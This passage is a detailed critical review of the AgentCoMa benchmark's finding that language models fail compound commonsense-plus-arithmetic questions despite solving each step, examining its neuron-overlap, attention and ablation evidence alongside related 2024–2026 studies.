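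Training for reasoning did not close the gap. Among the 16 models, the gap averaged 32 points for those trained with reinforcement learning and 27 for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The two groups contain different base models, so this does not show that reinforcement learning made the gap worse. The test also limited each answer to 2,048 tokens. Alazraki and colleagues considered this plenty for two easy steps, but some reasoning models write long answers and may have reached the limit before finishing.

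In about 74% of the wrong compound answers, the model had answered both sub-questions correctly. The share was 58% for models of up to 8 billion parameters and 83% for larger ones. The 74% figure and the averages in the table imply that models got both sub-questions right but the compound question wrong on roughly 36% of items, and got the compound question right despite missing at least one sub-question on about 7%. The 29-point gap is the difference between these two percentages, so it understates how often models failed to combine steps they had performed separately.

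A model could recall the right commonsense facts and still misapply them on the compound question. In one item, a fitness app awards a medal for each sports event with at least 20 active athletes. A user has gone jogging alone, played two soccer matches and four basketball games, and run a marathon. Llama 3.3 70B answered both sub-questions correctly. On the compound question, it wrote that basketball has five players per team and two teams per match, but still counted each game as having at least 20 athletes because there were "multiple matches per session". It therefore answered seven medals instead of three.

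In the human study, 45 people with at least a high-school education each answered 12 questions without a calculator, giving one answer to each of the 540 questions in the test set. Their compound score of 82.8% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the negative gap is consistent with no gap. Different people answered an item's sub-questions and its compound question, which may have lowered the score for getting both sub-questions right. Participants did worse than Llama 3.3 70B on each sub-question but better on the compound questions. So the model's failures can't be explained by compound questions being unusually hard for anyone who can do the steps.

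### Questions with two steps of the same type

If mixing the two kinds of reasoning causes the gap, the gap should be smaller on questions whose two steps are of the same kind. Alazraki and colleagues tested the same 16 models on two older benchmarks. MultiArith has 180 arithmetic problems, such as one asking how many customers a waiter has after 14 of 19 leave and 36 arrive. Bamboogle has 125 questions that chain two facts, such as one asking for the capital of the second-largest country in Africa.

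On MultiArith, nearly every model scored close to 100% on both the steps and the full problems, and the average gap was below one point. On Bamboogle, the models answered both sub-questions correctly for 53% of items and the full question for 52%. When a model got a full Bamboogle question wrong, it had also missed at least one sub-question in more than 80% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 35 points on AgentCoMa, but it scored 55.2% on both measures in Bamboogle and did slightly better on full MultiArith problems than on their steps.

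This is the best behavioural evidence that mixing types of reasoning matters, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. MultiArith dates from 2015 and Bamboogle from 2023, so models may have been trained on their questions or close variants. In the printed MultiArith examples, the calculation uses every number, whereas the garage question also gives the numbers of hammers and screwdrivers, which aren't needed for the answer.

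Other tests found large gaps within a single type of reasoning. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems that a stronger model had divided into intermediate goals. They gave six models, with 8 to 671 billion parameters, eight attempts at every goal and at the whole problem. On 33–48% of problems, depending on the model, the model solved every tested goal at least once but never the whole problem, even when the prompt included the correct answers to those goals. They call this the composition gap. Removing likely grading errors lowered the range to 24–37%.

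Wang and colleagues selected 354 problems that one small model had failed in eight attempts, even though it had solved each intermediate goal at least once, so these percentages are not estimates for mathematics in general. They also excluded the final step from the separate tests, since showing it would reveal the answer, so some of the failures may come from a hard final step rather than trouble combining the earlier ones.

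*Composition Collapse* (2026) found a similar problem when models had to chain together facts that they reliably knew individually. Two training methods produced models that knew practically the same facts but differed greatly in how well they chained them. For chains of equal length, the failure rate also varied by up to 66 percentage points depending on the structure of the task.

So a model can fail to combine steps of the same type, and the gaps on MultiArith and Bamboogle may be small partly because their questions combine steps in easy or familiar ways. A cleaner test would change the type of one step and keep everything else the same. For example, the garage question could list each tool's weight and say that everything over two kilograms goes in the cabinet. The model would still have to choose some tools and ignore others, but it could do so just by comparing numbers.

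### Changing the prompt and the order

A compound question leaves the commonsense choice implicit. To count the items that go in the cabinet in the garage question, the model has to work out for itself that it must first decide which ones belong there. To make that step explicit, Alazraki and colleagues used self-ask prompting, whose worked examples show a model writing out follow-up questions and answering them in turn. In the restaurant example, the first follow-up question is which of the cities are in Asia.

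With self-ask, the average gap fell only from 29 to 27 points. The ordinary prompt already showed worked examples with both steps, so self-ask may have added little information. Its effect varied widely between models. Accuracy on the compound questions rose from 33.3% to 44.4% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 33.9% to 20.0% for Art 3B. Failing to notice the hidden question could explain part of the gap in Llama 3.1 8B, but not in the models that self-ask did not help.

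Alazraki and colleagues also wrote 30 items in which the arithmetic comes first. In one, an asteroid will reach Earth's present position in 365 days and another will reach it in 200 days. The model has to calculate both times and then realise that Earth will be back in roughly the same place after a year, but not after 200 days. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.7% on the arithmetic questions, 70.0% on the commonsense questions and 36.7% on the compound questions.

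The paper takes these scores as a sign that the gap persists in either order, but the evidence is thin. A score of 36.7% on 30 items means 11 correct answers, with a margin of error of about 17 points. The paper does not give the share of items with both sub-questions correct, but if errors on the two were independent, it would be 0.767 × 0.700 = 54%. The gap would then be about 17 points, half the same model's gap on the main test. The reversed items also need at least two calculations instead of one, so they differ from the main test in more than order.

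### Adding numbers to the commonsense question

The commonsense sub-question, unlike the arithmetic one, usually leaves out the quantities in the compound question. To test whether this omission matters, Alazraki and colleagues added the numbers to the commonsense sub-questions but kept the questions otherwise the same. In an item about mopping, the new version gives the dimensions of both rooms, but the question is still only which floor can be mopped. With the numbers added, the commonsense sub-questions went from about two-thirds as long as the compound questions, on average, to nearly the same length.

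Commonsense accuracy fell in 15 of the 16 models. Alazraki and colleagues concluded that longer context could not be the main cause of the gap, because accuracy on the compound questions was much lower still. But a compound question also requires correct arithmetic, so a fairer comparison is with the probability of getting both steps right when the commonsense question contains the numbers.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers reduced commonsense accuracy from 81.1% to 62.8%. With arithmetic accuracy at 83.9%, and assuming that errors on the two steps are independent, the expected share of items with both steps correct is

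$$0.628 \times 0.839 = 0.527$$

The model answered 33.3% of the compound questions correctly, so the gap shrinks from 35 points to about 19. The same calculation for other models gives:

| | Commonsense accuracy, original | Commonsense accuracy, with numbers | Expected with both steps correct | Original gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 62.8 | 52.7 | 35.0 | 19.4 |
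| GeneralReasoner 4B | 82.2 | 73.3 | 64.4 | 37.2 | 27.7 |
| SimpleRL 8B | 68.9 | 50.6 | 40.2 | 31.7 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 91.7 | 88.1 | 16.7 | 14.8 |
| Average of 16 models | 88.1 | 80.8 | 73.3 | 28.7 | 22.2 |

The independence assumption is reasonable for the original sub-questions. Under it, the expected share of items with both correct for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.811 × 0.839 = 68.0%, and the observed share was 68.3%. For all 16 models, the expected share is within about two points of the observed one. Even without the assumption, the scores for Llama 3.1 8B limit the share with both steps correct to between 46.7% and 62.8%, so the adjusted gap is between 13 and 30 points.

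The extra numbers thus account for roughly a quarter of the average gap, which supports the conclusion that they are not its main cause. In the two models whose neurons Alazraki and colleagues examined, the share is nearly half for Llama 3.1 8B and about a quarter for GeneralReasoner 4B. A neuron-based explanation of the whole 35-point gap would therefore also have to explain why irrelevant numbers make Llama 3.1 8B worse at commonsense even when there is no arithmetic to do.

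Tests from 2026 isolate a similar effect with a single question, which asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. They have to drive, since the car must be there, but the short distance suggests walking. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared the probabilities that seven open-weight models gave to the two answers. Six gave walking the higher probability in all six phrasings of the question. They favoured driving only when the stated distance reached between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, depending on the model. Hiding or neutralising the distance moved every model towards driving. Changing the stated goal, the part of the question that implies the car must be there, had smaller and less consistent effects.

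Closed models also made the mistake. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) shows Google's Gemini recommending a walk when the distance is 50 metres. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with a short prompt that structured its reasoning. When the same structure was part of a longer prompt, like those used in commercial products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another. The car-wash question needs no arithmetic, and one question is weak evidence of a model's general ability. But these results show that a number can outweigh a commonsense requirement that a model is able to recognise.

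### Closed models and newer tests

The AgentCoMa paper's appendix gives preliminary results for closed models, the newest of which came out in early 2025. It does not report how often they answered both sub-questions correctly. The table estimates this by multiplying the two scores, again assuming independent errors:

| | Commonsense | Arithmetic | Both, estimated | Compound question | Estimated gap |
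|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68 | 60 | 41 | 28 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 76 | 55 | 68 | −13 |
| GPT-4.5 | 84 | 84 | 71 | 68 | 3 |
| o1 | 80 | 84 | 67 | 60 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 88 | 88 | 77 | 72 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 84 | 90 | 76 | 46 | 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94 | 98 | 92 | 67 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92 | 94 | 86 | 71 | 15 |

The OpenAI models seem to have much smaller gaps than the open-weight ones. GPT-4o answered only 72% of the commonsense sub-questions correctly, so its gap can be at most 4 points, however its errors are related. But the comparison with other models is unreliable, because the OpenAI models were tested on an early set of 60 items, which gives each score a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Their low scores on the sub-questions also suggest that the early items were harder or less carefully checked than the final ones.

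In October 2025, the public leaderboard of Alazraki and colleagues listed only the 16 models from their paper, all with scores dated 10 August 2025. The version of the paper published in July 2026 has no results for that year's leading models. The 29-point average therefore describes open-weight models available by mid-2025, and may be far too high for the best models of late 2026.

Those models have improved greatly on simple and everyday reasoning. On SimpleBench, a set of over 200 questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks, Claude Fable scored 81.9% and a group of nine people scored 83.7%. By November 2026, the claim that people outperform every model tested had been crossed out on the SimpleBench website. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on elementary tasks, each designed to need a single skill. The five best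 answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. When success required consistent answers across closely related versions of a task, their average fell to 85.8%. A single run, like those in AgentCoMa, doesn't measure this kind of inconsistency.

Neither benchmark was designed to measure what happens when a task combines several skills. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, did so with Skill²-Bench, whose tasks have two to ten steps. Consecutive steps come from different domains, such as mathematics, planning and science, and each step depends on earlier answers. The researchers compared accuracy in these tasks with accuracy on multi-step questions that need only one skill. Averaged over five domains, the results for some of the 12 models were:

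| | Single skill | Mixed skills | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 76.3 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0 | 70.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 4.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4 | 15.8 | 12.6 |

The three strongest models in Skill²-Bench lost much less accuracy than the models in AgentCoMa, but the two benchmarks measure the loss differently. Skill²-Bench asks a separate question at every step and averages the scores, whereas AgentCoMa leaves the first step implicit and scores only the final answer. Small losses per step add up over a whole task. For example, if accuracy on each of two steps fell from 95% to 90%, the chance of getting both right would fall from 90% to 81%. Skill²-Bench also has no separate commonsense domain. The strongest models lost 0.5 to 2.3 points in mathematics but 11 to 14 in planning.

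He and colleagues also measured how hard it is to switch from one skill, $a$, to another, $b$. They call the measure skill entropy:

$$\mathrm{SkE}(a,b) = \frac{\frac{1}{2}(A_a + A_b) + 0.1}{A_{ab} + 0.1}$$

$A_a$ and $A_b$ are the accuracies for each skill alone, and $A_{ab}$ is the average accuracy per step when a task uses $a$ and then $b$. If a model scores 0.8 and 0.6 on the two skills alone but averages 0.6 when it has to switch, the value is 0.8/0.7 = 1.14. A value above 1 means switching lowers accuracy. He and colleagues calculated these values with Claude Opus 4.7 and found that tasks with harder switches also lowered the scores of nearly all the other models. This suggests that models share some difficulties, though the measure does not explain why a particular switch is hard.

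The most common failure in later steps was to keep using the previous step's skill and answer format. He et al. then used reinforcement learning to train two small models to name the skill before answering each step, rewarding them for both the right skill and the right answer. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's benchmark score rose from 34.4% to 68.4%. Training can greatly improve performance on tasks that mix skills, at least in small models.

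## Which neurons the compound questions were found to use

To explain why models fail compound questions when they can do both steps, Alazraki and colleagues used QRNCA to locate the neurons behind each type of question. They started from a result by Chen and colleagues, who found that questions from different school subjects tend to depend on different neurons. If a model combines two kinds of reasoning, they argued, its neurons for the compound question should overlap substantially with those for both sub-questions. In the two models they examined, the overlap was substantial only for arithmetic:

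| Types of question compared | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GeneralReasoner 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense and arithmetic | 3% | 9% |
| Compound and arithmetic | 39% | 54% |
| Compound and commonsense | 3% | 10% |

GeneralReasoner 4B is a Qwen3 model trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning. Alazraki and colleagues chose models that differ in size and training, and studied only two because QRNCA needs so much computation. An earlier version of the paper covered only the Llama model.

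The most informative comparison is between the first and last rows. An arithmetic sub-question states which tools belong in the cabinet, so its overlap with the commonsense neurons is a baseline for when the model doesn't have to decide that itself. In the compound questions the model does have to decide, yet the overlap is practically the same.

### What the percentages could mean

Alazraki and colleagues do not state how they calculated the overlap. The figures are the same in both directions, which is consistent with the Jaccard formula, or with dividing the number of shared neurons by the size of one set if the sets are equally large. Chen and colleagues pooled the neurons of all questions in a subject and counted those that two subjects shared, but they did not give a denominator either. AgentCoMa reports "average" rates, so its figures may come from comparing the questions of each item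 separately.

If QRNCA selects 20 neurons per question and the figures are average Jaccard overlaps, a compound question shares about 11 neurons with its arithmetic sub-question and about one with its commonsense sub-question. If the figures are instead fractions of one question's 20 neurons, it shares about eight and fewer than one, respectively. Either way, the overlap is much larger for arithmetic than for commonsense.

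The formula matters more for whether 3% is above chance. Two random sets of 20 neurons from the Llama model's 458,752 would almost never share any, so even one shared neuron per item would be far above chance. Pooling the neurons from all 260 items would give up to 5,200 for each type of question. Two random sets of that size have an expected Jaccard overlap of 0.6%, or 2.3% if both are drawn from the same quarter of the network. An overlap of 3% would be only slightly above that second figure.

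At least 38% of the neurons for compound questions are in neither the arithmetic set nor the commonsense set. The compound set has a Jaccard overlap of 39% with the arithmetic set and 3% with the commonsense set. With sets of equal size, this means that 56% of the compound neurons are also arithmetic neurons and 6% are also commonsense neurons. Some of the remaining neurons may help to combine the steps, and others may be there only because QRNCA selects somewhat different neurons whenever the wording changes.

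Repeating the analysis with rephrased questions would show how much of this is noise. If two phrasings of the same compound question share only 40% of their neurons, an overlap of 39% with the arithmetic sub-question is about as high as it could be. The same test on the commonsense sub-questions would show whether their neurons reappear even when the same question is rephrased. They might be less stable than the arithmetic neurons, because the commonsense steps range from storing ham to classifying viruses.

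Greater overlap also does not correspond to higher accuracy across the two models. GeneralReasoner 4B has three times as much overlap between compound and commonsense neurons as the Llama model, but its compositionality gap is slightly larger (37 points compared with 35). Two models are too few to establish a relationship. All three overlaps are also higher in GeneralReasoner 4B, so its neuron sets may be less distinct in general.

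### Maps of the neurons

Alazraki and colleagues also mapped where the selected neurons lie in the Llama model. The map for compound questions closely resembles the one for arithmetic, and the commonsense neurons "appear largely inactive" in it. They report a similar pattern for GeneralReasoner 4B. Chen and colleagues mapped neurons in Llama-2-7B by their QRNCA scores and found that those for school subjects lay mainly in layers 15 to 18 and around layer 30 of 32.

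The maps add little independent evidence because they show the same neurons as the overlap figures. Only a neuron's layer is meaningful as a location, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary.

The word "inactive" can also be misleading, because QRNCA selects neurons by estimated contribution rather than activation. A commonsense neuron could be equally active on a compound question and its commonsense sub-question, yet still be missing from the compound map. Recording the activations of the commonsense neurons on compound questions would show whether they are inactive.

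### Rare training examples as an explanation

Alazraki and colleagues suggest that questions mixing commonsense and arithmetic are rare in training data. Faced with an unfamiliar combination, a model would fall back on neurons that training has tied to a single type of reasoning, in this case arithmetic. They support the first part of this explanation with Min-K%++, a score that researchers use to judge whether a text resembles a model's training data. For each token $x_t$ in a question, it compares the model's prediction with what actually came next:

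$$s_t = \frac{\log p(x_t) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $p(x_t)$ is the probability the model gave the token. The mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ describe the log probabilities of the tokens the model would produce at that point if it continued the text itself. A score of −2 means the token's log probability was two standard deviations below that mean. Min-K%++ averages the scores of only the lowest-scoring tokens, such as the bottom 20%, so a higher result suggests a more familiar kind of text.

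The compound questions scored lower than either sub-question in both ordinary instruction-tuned models and reasoning models, with a slightly larger difference in the reasoning models. But all the averages lie between about −2.25 and −2.00, so the differences are at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Wording could explain a difference of this size. The arithmetic sub-question about the garage repeats the names of the drill, the cords and the leaf blower, while the compound question has "all electrical items", and repeated words are often easier to predict. Min-K%++ uses only the least expected tokens, so a few words can affect the result.

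The garage question about tools weighing over two kilograms would be a useful comparison because it needs no commonsense but, like the original, leaves the choice of tools implicit. If it scored as low as the original, the unfamiliar feature would be the implicit choice rather than the mixture of reasoning types.

The second part of the explanation, that unfamiliar questions make a model fall back on arithmetic neurons, has not been tested. Researchers could train a model on compound questions and run QRNCA before and after training. If the explanation is right, the model should answer new compound questions more accurately, and the neurons it uses for them should overlap more with the commonsense neurons. If only accuracy rose, the model would have learned to answer these questions in some other way.

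### Attention to the question

Wrong answers to compound questions often contradict the question, as when Llama 3.3 70B counted ten basketball players as at least 20 athletes. Alazraki and colleagues suspected that the models were not making enough use of the question while writing their answers. They measured the "lookback ratio" of Llama 3.1 8B, which represents how much attention goes to the given context while the model generates a response. The standard deviations below are converted to percentage points:

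| Type of question | Attention to the context (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 71.49 | 2.1 |
| Arithmetic | 72.20 | 2.9 |
| Compound | 70.75 | 3.0 |

As expected, the ratio is lowest for compound questions, and every difference between types is statistically significant (p = 0.007 for both comparisons with commonsense and p = 0.00001 for arithmetic against compound). But the differences are small compared with the variation among questions of the same type, which is typically two to three points. Attention to the context is 1.45 points lower for compound questions than for arithmetic ones and 0.74 points lower than for commonsense ones.

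The two types of sub-question also differ from each other by 0.71 points, although the model answers both with similar accuracy (81% and 84%). A difference of about that size between commonsense and compound questions is therefore unlikely to explain why accuracy falls to 33% on the compound ones.

Answers to compound questions are probably also longer, since they contain both steps, and the amount of text already written may affect how a model divides its attention. A more direct test would compare correct and incorrect answers to compound questions at the same stage of the solution, such as when the model decides whether each basketball game qualifies for a medal. Lower attention to the rule about 20 athletes in the incorrect answers would support the explanation much better than an average over whole answers does.

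### Similar wording and the same answer

The compound question about the garage differs from its arithmetic sub-question in only one phrase, and both have the same answer. Across AgentCoMa, arithmetic sub-questions are only 3% longer on average than compound questions.

Converting the questions to multiple choice could increase the similarity. If Alazraki and colleagues took the wrong options from similar questions, as Chen and colleagues did, the compound and arithmetic questions about the garage would both have numbers as options, while the commonsense question would have lists of objects. Neurons that help a model pick the right number would then count towards the overlap between compound and arithmetic questions, even if the model performed the commonsense step perfectly.

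Using numbers from other questions as wrong options could also make the answer easy to guess. AgentCoMa's examples include 14 square metres of mopped floor, £30 for milk and 850 kilocalories left to burn. If the options for the garage question were 5, 14, 30 and 850, a model could rule out 30 and 850 just because there are only 18 tools. Better wrong options would come from particular mistakes, such as 18 for counting everything and 13 for counting the hammers and screwdrivers.

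Alazraki and colleagues had already written questions that could help to separate reasoning type from wording and answer format:

| Questions to compare with the compound questions | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| Commonsense sub-questions with the numbers added | Whether the 3% overlap is low because the original commonsense sub-questions lack the numbers |
| Arithmetic sub-questions from other items | Whether the 39% overlap comes from arithmetic in general or from the details of each item |
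| The sub-questions of the 30 reversed items, each compared with its own compound question | Whether the overlap follows arithmetic or the type of answer |

The reversed items are the most useful of these because the arithmetic comes first and the final answer is a choice. In one, Marika wants to spend the rest of her life travelling. She could spend two years in each of 75 countries, which would take 150 years, or three months in each of 195 countries, which would take just under 49 years. The answer is the second plan, since nobody lives long enough for the first. The neurons for this question should overlap mainly with those for its arithmetic step if models fall back on arithmetic neurons, or with those for its commonsense step if the overlap depends on the type of answer.

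### Correct and incorrect answers

QRNCA always estimated which neurons support the correct answer, but Llama 3.1 8B answered two-thirds of the compound questions incorrectly when it wrote out its reasoning. If the model answers 18 to the garage question, QRNCA still estimates which neurons support 5, the correct answer. When the model is wrong, QRNCA therefore identifies neurons that weakly favour the right answer and may miss those that led to the wrong one.

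The overlap figures also combine questions that the model got right with questions it got wrong. If models fail because they don't use the commonsense neurons, the overlap with those neurons should be higher when they succeed. The most relevant items are those where the model answered both sub-questions correctly (about 123 of the 180 test items for the Llama model). Among these, researchers could compare the overlap when the model got the compound question right with the overlap when it got it wrong.

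The published average already limits how large that difference can be. Suppose the 3% is an average over individual items, and the model gets a third of them right in the format that QRNCA uses. Even if the overlap were zero on every failed item, the average for the correct ones would be only

$$\frac{0.03}{0.333} = 0.09$$

An overlap of 9% would mean that the model reached its correct answers without most of the neurons that QRNCA found for the commonsense sub-questions, so a lack of those neurons would not explain its failures well. For GeneralReasoner 4B, the same calculation gives a limit of 27%, so the overlap could differ more between its correct and incorrect answers.

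For failed questions, a second analysis could use the model's wrong answer as the target. Comparing the neurons that promote 18 with those that promote 5 would show whether the commonsense neurons make the wrong answer less likely, make it more likely or have no effect.

### A single letter or written reasoning

The models wrote out their reasoning in the accuracy tests, whereas QRNCA normally has them reply with only an option letter. Alazraki and colleagues do not describe their prompts or options, but their co-author Lihu Chen developed QRNCA, so they probably used a similar procedure. If so, the neuron results come from a different task than the one on which the models showed a 35- to 37-point gap.

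To choose a letter immediately, the two models must do both steps before producing any text, and they may be much worse at this than at solving the question in writing. If their accuracy is close to 25%, the chance level with four options, the neurons may reflect how the models guess more than how they reason. Reporting accuracy on the same multiple-choice prompts would settle this.

When a model writes out its reasoning, it does the two steps at different points in the text. It first names the drill, the cords and the leaf blower, so the result of the commonsense step is already in the text when it writes the total. What remains is almost the same as the arithmetic sub-question. At that point, even a model that answers correctly would normally show a high overlap with arithmetic neurons and a low overlap with commonsense neurons. To look for the commonsense step in a written answer, researchers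 would have to measure the neurons while the model is choosing the tools.

### The discount for shared neurons

QRNCA's 30% limit on recurring neurons could remove neurons that compound and commonsense questions share. If the collection contained equal numbers of all three question types, a neuron that contributes to half of the commonsense questions and half of the compound ones would appear in a third of the clusters. QRNCA would discard it, although Alazraki and colleagues were looking for neurons of this kind.

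The paper does not state which questions are in the collection or whether the 30% limit still applied. Repeating the analysis without the discount would show how far the low overlap depends on it. The unfiltered sets would include neurons for option letters and common words, so the overlaps would probably all be higher. The important comparison would still be whether compound questions share more neurons with commonsense questions than arithmetic sub-questions do.

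*Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the choice of internal signal affects which neurons researchers find, and that the number of relevant neurons varies between types of fact. If the number also varies between types of reasoning, keeping at most 20 neurons for every question could capture most of those that matter for arithmetic but only a small part of those that matter for commonsense. The paper also found that shared subjects did not fully explain the overlap between neurons for different types of fact, so shared wording may not explain all of the 39% overlap in AgentCoMa.

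### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

Alazraki and colleagues did not repeat the tests in which Chen and colleagues doubled the neurons' values or set them to zero. They therefore have no direct evidence that either model needs its "commonsense neurons" to answer the commonsense sub-questions, or that using those neurons would help with the compound questions.

Setting the commonsense neurons to zero would test both claims about which questions need them. If accuracy fell on the commonsense sub-questions but not on the compound questions, the model would be answering the compound questions without these neurons. If accuracy fell on both, the neurons would matter for compound questions despite the low overlap.

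Doubling the missing neurons' values would be a poor test of whether they cause the failures, because doubling a value close to zero changes almost nothing. Researchers could instead run the compound question with those neurons set to the values they had on the commonsense sub-question. If the model then answered 5 instead of 18, that would be much better evidence for the explanation than any overlap figure.

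Alazraki and colleagues also did not analyze neurons for compound questions with two steps of the same type. They used Bamboogle and MultiArith, which contain such questions, only to measure accuracy. For example, to name the capital of Africa's second-largest country, a model has to identify the Democratic Republic of the Congo and then recall that its capital is Kinshasa. The full question has the same answer as the second step, as in AgentCoMa.

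If the neurons for such questions overlapped with those for both steps, the pattern in AgentCoMa would look specific to mixed reasoning. If they overlapped almost entirely with those for the second step, the pattern would more likely reflect a tendency of QRNCA to find the neurons closest to the final answer. Llama 3.1 8B answers 55% of the full Bamboogle questions correctly, which would give enough successes and failures to analyse separately.

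Most of these experiments need only modest computing power. Chen and colleagues ran QRNCA on Llama-2-7B in an average of two minutes per question, using three older graphics processors. At that rate, all 540 questions in AgentCoMa's test set would take 18 hours. Chen and colleagues have published their code, but in September 2025 the instructions in Alazraki and colleagues' repository covered only running models and scoring answers. No one appears to have published a replication of the neuron analysis or a direct reply to it.

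## What fails when the neurons are disabled

Alazraki and colleagues estimated which neurons contribute to an answer but did not test whether the model needs those neurons. Other researchers have disabled the neurons they selected for one task, then measured accuracy on that task and on others. If accuracy falls by similar amounts on all the tasks, the neurons matter but are not specific to the task they were selected for.

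A comparison with random neurons is also necessary, because almost any damage can lower accuracy. In an early example, *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought* (2024) added noise to neurons it had selected for arithmetic reasoning in Llama-2-7B, and accuracy fell from 16.8% to 4.5%. Adding noise to randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 11.4%, so general damage could account for nearly half of the loss.

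### Eight tasks in Llama-2

*Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?* (Song, He and colleagues, 2024) studied eight tasks in Llama-2-7B-chat. One tests commonsense reasoning about cause and effect by asking the model whether the second of two sentences describes a result of the first.

Each prompt contained instructions, five worked examples and special tokens that mark where each part begins and ends. Song and colleagues added noise to the model at one token position at a time. The probability of the correct answer fell most with noise at the special tokens, so they used only those tokens to select neurons. They computed gradients of the model's error in predicting the special tokens and chose the neurons whose gate weights had the largest gradients. For each task they selected 17,613 neurons, or 5% of all neurons, and disabled them by multiplying their activations by 0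 or 0.05.

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after they disabled the neurons for five of the tasks:

| Neurons selected for | Same task, before | Same task, after | Other tasks, before | Other tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 68.8 | 3.3 | 55.0 | 18.4 |
| Emotion in tweets | 37.4 | 2.2 | 59.5 | 19.7 |
| Classifying legal sentences | 76.0 | 16.4 | 54.0 | 24.4 |
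| Matching medical questions | 47.7 | 27.8 | 58.0 | 34.3 |
| Cause and effect | 54.4 | 35.7 | 57.1 | 29.8 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 56.8 | 13.8 | 56.8 | 26.8 |
| Random neurons, average | 56.8 | 55.3 | 56.8 | 54.2 |

Disabling the selected neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 43 points on the task used to select them and 30 points on the other tasks. Disabling random neurons made little difference, so the selected ones matter, but they are only partly specific to their tasks because accuracy on the other tasks fell too.

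The cause-and-effect neurons were not specific to their task by this measure. Disabling them lowered accuracy by 19 points on cause and effect and by 27 points on the other tasks. When Song and colleagues disabled the cause-and-effect neurons, the model kept 66% of its normal accuracy on cause and effect, but when they disabled the sentiment neurons, it kept only 36%. The model's normal accuracy on the task was 54.4%, barely better than guessing on what appears to be a choice between two answers, so there may have been little commonsense reasoning to disrupt.

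The damaged model seems to have stopped following the prompt, so many of the losses probably don't reflect worse reasoning. It scored 3.3% on the sentiment task, where even a model that could not recognise sentiment should score about 50% by guessing between the two possible answers. In an example from Song and colleagues, it starts writing about stars in pop culture instead of classifying the tweet. Its text remained fluent, and its ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed.

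The selection method makes this likely because a neuron could score highly by helping the model predict where an example ends, which is useful in all eight tasks. To find neurons for a particular kind of reasoning, researchers need a score that depends on getting the answer right.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues scored neurons using attribution patching on minimal pairs. Of the 46 tasks in their four domains, 20 test formal reasoning, 9 physical reasoning, 9 social reasoning and 8 language. Several formal tasks present the same kind of sum in digits and in words. Most of the language tasks test grammar, but one involves naming the category that a list of things belongs to.

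The researchers tested six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model) and disabled them while the model worked on a different task. This is a stricter test than the one by Song and colleagues, because a neuron has to be useful beyond the task used to select it.

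Suppose the neurons come from the buoyancy task and the test is on solubility. In one solubility question, someone stirs ground pottery into water, and the correct answer is that it settles. In the alternative version, someone drops hard toffee into boiling water, and it dissolves. The researchers run the pottery question but give the buoyancy neurons the activations they have on the toffee question. The model's answer should move towards "dissolves" if these neurons also carry information about solubility, and should remain "settles" if they don't.

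The results for all 2,070 combinations of tasks, averaged over the models, were:

| Domain | Neuron overlap within the domain (%) | Neuron overlap with other domains (%) | Loss on other tasks in the domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) | Loss when other domains' neurons are disabled (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
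| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| All tasks | 12.9 | 3.0 | 25.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Disabling a task's neurons thus reduced accuracy about ten times as much within its domain as outside it. The pattern held in all six models. This is much better evidence for separate sets of neurons than overlap alone, because it shows that the neurons affect answers, and mostly within one domain.

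The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning. The formal domain has more than twice as many tasks as any other, so it accounts for 380 of the 580 combinations within a domain. Giving the four domains equal weight reduces the average to 19.1 points. Some formal tasks also differ in little more than notation, so it is unsurprising that they share neurons.

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Disabling neurons from another social task lowered scores by 7.9 points, and disabling neurons from other domains lowered them by 3.7. Neither test comparing losses within and outside the social domain was statistically significant (p = 0.074 and p = 0.146).

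The 3.0% overlap between domains is small, but it is about sixty times what would be expected for two random sets of this size, so the domains are not completely separate. Alazraki and colleagues also found a 3% overlap between arithmetic and commonsense neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, but the match is probably a coincidence, because QRNCA selects far fewer neurons and filters out those that recur often.

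### Does commonsense have one set of neurons?

AgentCoMa's definition of commonsense includes physical, social and category knowledge, which Han and colleagues divide among three domains. If models use different neurons for these domains, a single set of "commonsense neurons" would combine neurons from all three, and most of the set might be irrelevant to any one question.

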